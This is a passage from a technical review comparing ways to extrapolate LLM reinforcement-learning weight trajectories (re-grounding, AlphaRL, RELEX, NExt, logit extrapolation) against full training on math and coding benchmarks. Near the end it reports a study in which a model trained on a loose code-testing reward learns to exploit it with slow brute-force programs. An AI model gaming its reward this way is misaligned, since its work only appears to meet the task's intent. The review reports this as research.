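Wang and colleagues tested and rejected three simple explanations. The first was that reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that any path would look straight. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, as did the weights in the run with ten times the learning rate. The second was that AdamW smooths the path by averaging recent gradients, but plain gradient descent gave almost the same result. The third was that earlier SFT had left the model in an unusually flat region, which the team ruled out by running GRPO directly on the pretrained Qwen3-8B.

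The paper attributes the weights' steady drift to noise in the reward. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so any single update is mostly noise, and rare or subtle patterns get lost in it. Patterns that appear in many successful answers survive the averaging. The model keeps learning those patterns, so its weights keep moving in the same direction.

The team support this with a theorem. Write p for the model's current success rate and v for the average gradient of the log-probability of a successful answer at the start of training. Near the starting weights, the expected GRPO gradient is then approximately

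$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v$$

The direction v is fixed, and only the length changes, from 0.5 at a success rate of 20% to 2 at 80%. However, the theorem assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, and its error bound grows as they move away. It therefore relies on much the same small weight changes that the experiments seemed to rule out as the cause. The theorem also doesn't depend on how noisy the reward is.

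The noise-injection test is more direct. It randomly reversed the sign of the loss on some tokens during ordinary SFT, so that training pushed the model away from those tokens instead of towards them. This raised the median R² from 0.426 to 0.582. Reversing the sign for whole sequences, each cut off at a random point, raised it to 0.568. With more noise, R² fell again. So noise can straighten a path, but it closed less than half of the gap to reinforcement learning. Some of the effect may come from slower learning, because a run that is still far from its goal is less likely to have changed direction.

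### Predicting a later checkpoint

To predict the weights at a future step t′ from checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁, Wang and colleagues use

$$W_{t'}=W_{t_0}+\frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,\big(W_{t_1}-W_{t_0}\big)$$

With t₀ = 0 this is the ExPO rule, and the fraction is the total multiple 1 + α. When the team predicted later weights from those at steps 0 and 300 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's run, the predicted model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until about t′ = 900 and then fell, so the best α was about 2. Actual training continued to improve accuracy, from 34.9% at step 800 to 38.3% at step 1,200.

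The team recommends using the last checkpoint of a run as t₁ and one from 20% to 30% of the way through as t₀, to leave out the unstable early phase. The best multiple depends on the task, and they find it by testing on validation problems, as Zheng's team did for ExPO.

### Periodic re-grounding

Checkpoint extrapolation has no correction step, as *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) notes in a comparison of extrapolation methods. Wang's team add one by alternating real training with extrapolation, which they call periodic re-grounding:

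1. Train for m steps with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Subtract the weights at the start of this stretch from those at its end, and divide by m to get the average change per step.
3. Add this average change to the weights n times, without generating any answers or computing any gradients.
4. Return to step 1 with the new weights, and repeat until the training budget runs out.

Each stretch of real training can correct errors from the previous jump, much as the next step corrects an overshoot in Nesterov's momentum. With m = 20 and n = 100, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. Those 180 steps made up nine cycles, each with 20 real steps and 100 skipped ones, for a total of 1,080. The skipped steps therefore improved the model nearly as much as real ones would have.

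The saving was much smaller at a higher target. The schedule with m = n = 100 reached 40% accuracy after 900 real steps, a 1.6-fold saving. The 6.1-fold figure is also based on training steps at a single accuracy level on a benchmark of 30 problems.

The team also compared the two methods after equal numbers of real steps:

| Real steps | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, re-grounding | Four-benchmark average, ordinary | Four-benchmark average, re-grounding |
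|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.7% | 33.2% | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 33.9% | 36.7% | 43.5% | 45.6% |
| 800 | 34.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| 1,200 | 38.3% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 46.8% |

Re-grounding was ahead on all three mathematics benchmarks at every budget. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it was slightly ahead twice and slightly behind twice.

Raising the learning rate is a simpler way to move faster, but increasing it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ lowered the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 32%. Wang and colleagues found that a single gradient has a correlation of less than 0.03 with the main direction of training, so a larger learning rate mostly multiplies noise. Averaging over several steps before multiplying helps. If the noise in successive steps were independent, a correlation of 0.03 for one step would become about 0.13 for the change over 20 steps and 0.46 over 300. Even a 20-step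 average is therefore mostly noise, so it is surprising that multiplying it by five works as well as it does.

### Extrapolating the outputs

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the logits of two checkpoints instead of their weights. The formula is the one from decoding-time realignment, with an early checkpoint in place of the SFT checkpoint. Compared with ordinary training, the results were:

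| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Extrapolated logits |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 41.9% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| Average | 44.8% | 46.7% |

The average gain is 1.9 percentage points, or 4.2% of the original score. Extrapolation did better than continued training, though the two should match if the outputs keep moving in a line. The team suggests that late training does damage that extrapolation avoids. In particular, reinforcement learning can make a model put so much probability on a few answers that it stops exploring others, and the weights stopped moving linearly around the time this happened.

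Logit extrapolation did less well in a later comparison by Wei, Zhu and colleagues, whose own method is described below. They extrapolated logits from the first 15% to 20% of three training runs. On all three models, the result was clearly worse than full training, and worse than extrapolating the weights from the same part of the run. Logit extrapolation may work better near the end of a run, where it needs to add only a little.

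### AlphaRL and the leading pattern of each update

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, extrapolate only a small part of the weight change. Like the low-rank extrapolation of Perin's team, their method splits the change in each weight matrix into simple patterns ordered by size:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

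Here the u and v vectors have length 1, and each σ is the size of its pattern. The team kept only the first pattern in every matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the starting model. On average, this recovered 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy. The method didn't work for models trained by SFT or distillation, whose updates were ten to a hundred times larger and spread over more patterns.

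Enlarging the first pattern is itself a kind of extrapolation. If that pattern holds 4% of an update's squared size, it must be multiplied by five to match the full update's size. The 99% figure therefore means that a model can get the same accuracy by going much further along the first pattern, though the other patterns may still have contributed during training.

The second finding is that the leading pattern changes in a predictable way, which the team use in a method called AlphaRL:

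1. Find the leading pattern of every matrix at several early checkpoints, and scale it as above.
2. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.
3. For each matrix, fit a linear relation between the scaled vector u₁ and the accuracy.
4. Set the accuracy to its target value, read off the matching vector, combine it with v₁ and add the result to the starting weights.

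AlphaRL thus extrapolates towards a target accuracy instead of a training step. The linear fits had an average R² of 0.91, but this is weak evidence because a regression with thousands of coordinates and a handful of checkpoints can fit even random vectors closely. The predicted vectors differed from the real later ones by less than 5% on average, which is stronger evidence.

The team tested AlphaRL on Qwen3-8B-Base with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The scores are averages over six reasoning benchmarks:

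| Algorithm | After 10% of training | With AlphaRL | After 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.6% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| GRPO | 39.4% | 43.4% | 45.3% | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| RLOO | 39.9% | 43.7% | 46.4% | 48.5% | 50.8% |

Cai and colleagues say AlphaRL speeds up training by up to 2.5 times while retaining more than 96% of the performance, because it needs only 40% of the training. But the models had already reached 87% to 91% of their final score by that point, so the share of the remaining gap that AlphaRL closed is a better measure. It closed 99% of the gap for DAPO, 66% for GRPO and 47% for RLOO.

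The target may also give the method an unfair advantage. The team set it to a "relative accuracy" of 1, and elsewhere in their paper that term means accuracy divided by that of the fully trained model. If it means the same here, someone who stopped training at 40% wouldn't know what accuracy to aim for, because they wouldn't have a fully trained model to measure.

There is also a loss of performance outside mathematics. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept only the enlarged leading pattern in four models trained purely by RLVR, then tested them on following instructions, general knowledge and safety. Fifteen of the 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. In the largest model (32 billion parameters), instruction-following dropped from 53.4 to 46.7 and safety from 86.6 to 82.2.

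Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller patterns preserve these abilities. Enlarging the leading pattern seems a likelier cause of the loss, since pushing one pattern much further than training did could well damage other abilities. Removing the smaller patterns would by itself only bring a model closer to its starting point. But with the leading pattern alone, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.2 on general knowledge, below both its 74.3 after full training and the 74.6 of what appears to be its starting model.

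### A single direction for the whole run

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, also describe their method, RELEX, as "rank-1", but they mean something different. AlphaRL looks for the largest pattern within one matrix at one checkpoint. RELEX treats the whole matrix as one long vector and looks for the direction that best describes its movement over all the early checkpoints:

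1. Save a checkpoint after each of the first T steps, and subtract the starting weights from every one.
2. For each tensor, stack these differences and compute the single direction v that accounts for most of their variation.
3. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along v, and fit a straight line to these distances against the training step.
4. Extend the line to the target step, and move that far along v from the starting weights.

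ExPO and Wang's weight rule use only two checkpoints, so noise in either one affects the result. RELEX uses all the early checkpoints, which averages out some of the noise.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models for 500 steps of GRPO and gave each method the first 75 or 100 steps, which is 15% or 20% of the cost. Each cell shows accuracy on MATH, the source of the training problems, followed by the average over MATH and five other mathematics benchmarks:

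| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2 / 19.1 | 64.0 / 26.2 | 73.9 / 30.8 |
| Full training | 71.5 / 28.4 | 85.5 / 42.3 | 88.5 / 47.1 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 / 26.3 | 80.7 / 36.6 | 85.0 / 41.5 |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9 / 25.0 | 79.2 / 36.7 | 81.8 / 40.7 |
| ExPO | 67.7 / 27.2 | 82.7 / 39.8 | 85.5 / 41.7 |
| Wang's weight rule | 70.4 / 28.3 | 82.8 / 40.3 | 87.2 / 43.7 |
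| RELEX | 71.6 / 30.0 | 85.6 / 43.0 | 87.4 / 46.2 |

RELEX matched full training on the two smaller models and came close on the largest, but much of the improvement had already happened by the time extrapolation began. On the 1.5B model, extrapolating from step 75 to step 100 gave a score of 67.8%, achieving 84% of the full run's gain. Extrapolating a further 400 steps added only 3.8 points. The comparison also omits the early checkpoints' scores, so it doesn't show how much each method improved on them.

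RELEX's accuracy depends less on the direction v than on the straight-line fit. Fitting lines to the raw weights instead gave the 1.5B model 70.7% on MATH, compared with 71.6% for RELEX. Using five directions gave 70.6%, and using ten gave 70.5%. A cubic curve fitted the early steps but then sent the weights far off course, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

### Drift from the true path

How far RELEX can look ahead depends on the model and on the number of steps observed. These are MATH scores for predictions of three future checkpoints:

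| Model | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Observing more steps made long predictions much safer for the 8B model but much worse for the 4B model, and nobody has explained why. The paper's abstract describes continued improvement when predicting step 1,000 from the first 50 steps, but in these results all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, and the 8B model ended far below its starting score of 73.9%.

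Wei and colleagues also compared the weights predicted from the first 75 steps of the 1.5B run with the real ones. The cosine similarity between the predicted and true weight changes (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, while the predicted change grew from 1.26 to 2.70 times the size of the true one.

If we treat these averages as describing a single vector, the part of the predicted change at step 500 that points along the true change is 2.70 × 0.35, or about 0.95 times the length of the true change. The part perpendicular to it is about 2.5 times that length, so the predicted model is further from the real step-500 checkpoint than the starting model is. It still scores 71.6% on MATH, against 71.5% for the real checkpoint. RELEX therefore finds a different model with similar accuracy, and the two may well behave differently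 on anything the benchmarks don't cover.

The geometry is close to that of a random walk. Suppose the weights took random steps in a very high-dimensional space, with no preferred direction at all. The same calculations would then give:

| Measurement | RLVR run | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top five directions' variation in the first | 81% (one tensor) | 84% |
| R² of the movement along the first direction | Above 0.98 (most tensors) | 0.96 |
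| Cosine similarity at steps 100 and 500 | 0.72 and 0.35 | 0.78 and 0.35 |
| Relative size at steps 100 and 500 | 1.26 and 2.70 | 1.17 and 2.47 |

Nearly linear movement along a dominant direction is therefore not evidence that training follows a simple path. Most of the weight change in this run could be noise. The accuracy results show that the change also contains a useful drift, since a random direction wouldn't improve a model's mathematics. Extrapolation multiplies both the drift and any noise, and the model apparently tolerates a lot of noise before it breaks down.

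### Nonlinear extrapolation

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, tested linearity by fitting lines to the leading patterns of the updates at the first ten checkpoints and using them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameters, R² was below zero, meaning that the line predicted the later values less accurately than their average would have. This doesn't contradict the high values that Wang's team found, because a line can fit a completed path well and still predict its next section poorly.

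Their alternative, NExt, trains a small neural network to predict how the leading patterns will change. The main model trains for 150 steps with LoRA, which concentrates more of the update in the leading pattern, and saves a checkpoint every ten steps. The small network learns from these to predict the change over the next 50 steps. NExt multiplies the predicted change by 1.5, adds it to the weights and trains for another 100 steps. This makes 250 real steps, 37.5% fewer than the 400 of the full run. The average scores on mathematics benchmarks were:

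| Qwen2.5 Instruct model | GRPO, 250 steps | GRPO, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 steps | Linear, all weights, 250 steps | NExt, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.9% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| 3B | 29.5% | 30.7% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 23.1% | 24.0% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 24.2% |
| 14B | 26.3% | 27.7% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 28.3% |

NExt slightly beat the 400-step run on every model. The linear methods beat ordinary training with the same number of steps in only two of eight cases, and one of those leads was 0.1 points. This comparison, which is missing from the RELEX results, suggests that linear extrapolation can save much less training than the papers proposing it report.

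It is less clear that curvature explains NExt's success. When Wei and colleagues replaced the straight line in RELEX with a neural network, accuracy was 0.5 points higher at step 500 but 0.5 points lower at step 200. NExt's 100 real steps after the jump may matter more, since they correct errors as re-grounding does. Nobody seems to have compared NExt directly with either RELEX or periodic re-grounding.

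### Changing behaviour without solving more problems

All these methods extrapolate along a run that makes the model more accurate. *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the Meta study of code-writing models, instead extrapolates from two separate runs that differ only in how strictly the reward tests the programs.

The team started every run from the same SFT checkpoint. The loosest reward tested a program only on inputs shorter than about 100 characters, which a slow brute-force program can pass. The strictest used every test, including large inputs that need an efficient algorithm. A model trained with the loose reward therefore learns to exploit it by writing slow programs. The team subtracted the loose model's weights from the strict model's to get a direction away from this behavior, then extrapolated along it past the strict model.

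They then sorted the programs for hard LiveCodeBench problems by outcome. As the weights moved towards and past the strict model, fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers or crashed. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the share of solved problems stayed almost flat from half a length beyond the loose model to half a length beyond the strict one. Further out, this share fell because the models used up their token budget before finishing an answer.

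Some of the slow programs might also have been wrong, which would make the trade-off look larger than it was. To check, the team reran them with 100 times the time limit and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. This reclassified 5% to 32% of the slow programs as wrong, depending on the setting, but the trade-off remained.

Extrapolation did make correct programs faster. With α = 1 past the strict model, they ran 1.14 times as fast on the 141 problems that both models solved, and 1.3 times as fast where the strict model's program had taken more than a second. The set of solved problems also changed. Of the hard problems, 24% were solved at every point along the line, 28% at none, and 47% at only some. Pooling answers from five models along the line therefore solved 3.3% more problems than drawing all 250 answers from the best single model, though the team chose the pool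 using the same problems.

The first-order argument predicts this flat solve rate, since the two models solved about equally many problems before extrapolation. A weight difference can therefore represent a real and controllable change in behaviour, and remain stable well past both checkpoints, without improving the model.
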